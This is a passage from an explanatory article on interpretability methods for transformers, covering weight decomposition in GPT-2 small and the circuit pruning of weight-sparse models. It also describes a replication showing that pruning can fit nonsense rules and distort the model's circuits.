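Within those limits, the method can suggest where to look. Cao and colleagues decomposed all 72 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small and studied the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Subtracting one query part and one key part from a head in layer 8 largely suppressed the attention pattern described in earlier research on which heads matter for this task. In another example, a part that responds to names such as NBC and Fox feeds into one that is active in texts about news in general. This is close to a stored association between a broadcaster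 and its business. However, the evidence is a score for how well the two parts line up and how often they are active together, which is weaker evidence than the effect of removing them.

### Models with few weights to begin with

Another approach is to train a model that needs less decomposing. Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers in which all but a small fraction of the weights are zero. They then pruned these models for narrow tasks by searching for a small set of nodes, such as individual neurons, that could do the task while holding every other node at its average value. The resulting circuits were smaller than those from ordinary models and looked easy to interpret. Everything in them was part of the real model, but the choice of which nodes to keep was fitted to each task.

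A later replication confirmed most of this but found a problem with the pruning. In one task, the model reads a clause such as "when Rita smiled," and has to continue with "she", or with "he" for a male name. A circuit of about ten nodes was enough to do this. The replication then replaced the correct answers with nonsense, "when" for female names and "is" for male ones. The model had never learned to do this, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave these answers more than 95% of the time.

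The nonsense rule came from the choice of nodes. There are more than 10⁶⁶ ways to choose 30 nodes out of 2,000, so a selection can carry a lot of information even when no weights change. The selection plays the same role as a probe's parameters, and the nonsense task reveals its capacity to fit arbitrary rules, as Hewitt and Liang's random tags do for a probe. The real task needed fewer nodes than the nonsense one, so a circuit's size is some evidence that it reflects the model, but a small circuit with a good score isn't enough to prove it.

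The circuits for sensible tasks had faults too. In the original model, one attention head attended from the end of the clause back to the name. In the pruned model, the same head attended equally to every token, and the model still got the right answer because the remaining nodes were active only on names. Pruning also changed the meaning of some nodes. One that responded to male names in the original model responded to female names, with the opposite sign, after pruning.

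Layer normalisation partly explains this. When pruning removes most of the nodes' contributions, the rescaling magnifies the rest, so a few nodes that originally had little influence can determine the answer. Holding the scale at its original value made the circuits much larger.

The replication also tested whether circuits generalise. The model read sentences with two names and had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first. All the sentences used for pruning had one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. Of 100 pruning runs on one model, 77 produced circuits that did well on such sentences. Many of those circuits gave almost no probability to the right answer when both names had the same gender, although the full model gave it 81% on average. Fixing the normalisation scale reduced this problem in that model but made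 it worse in a smaller one.
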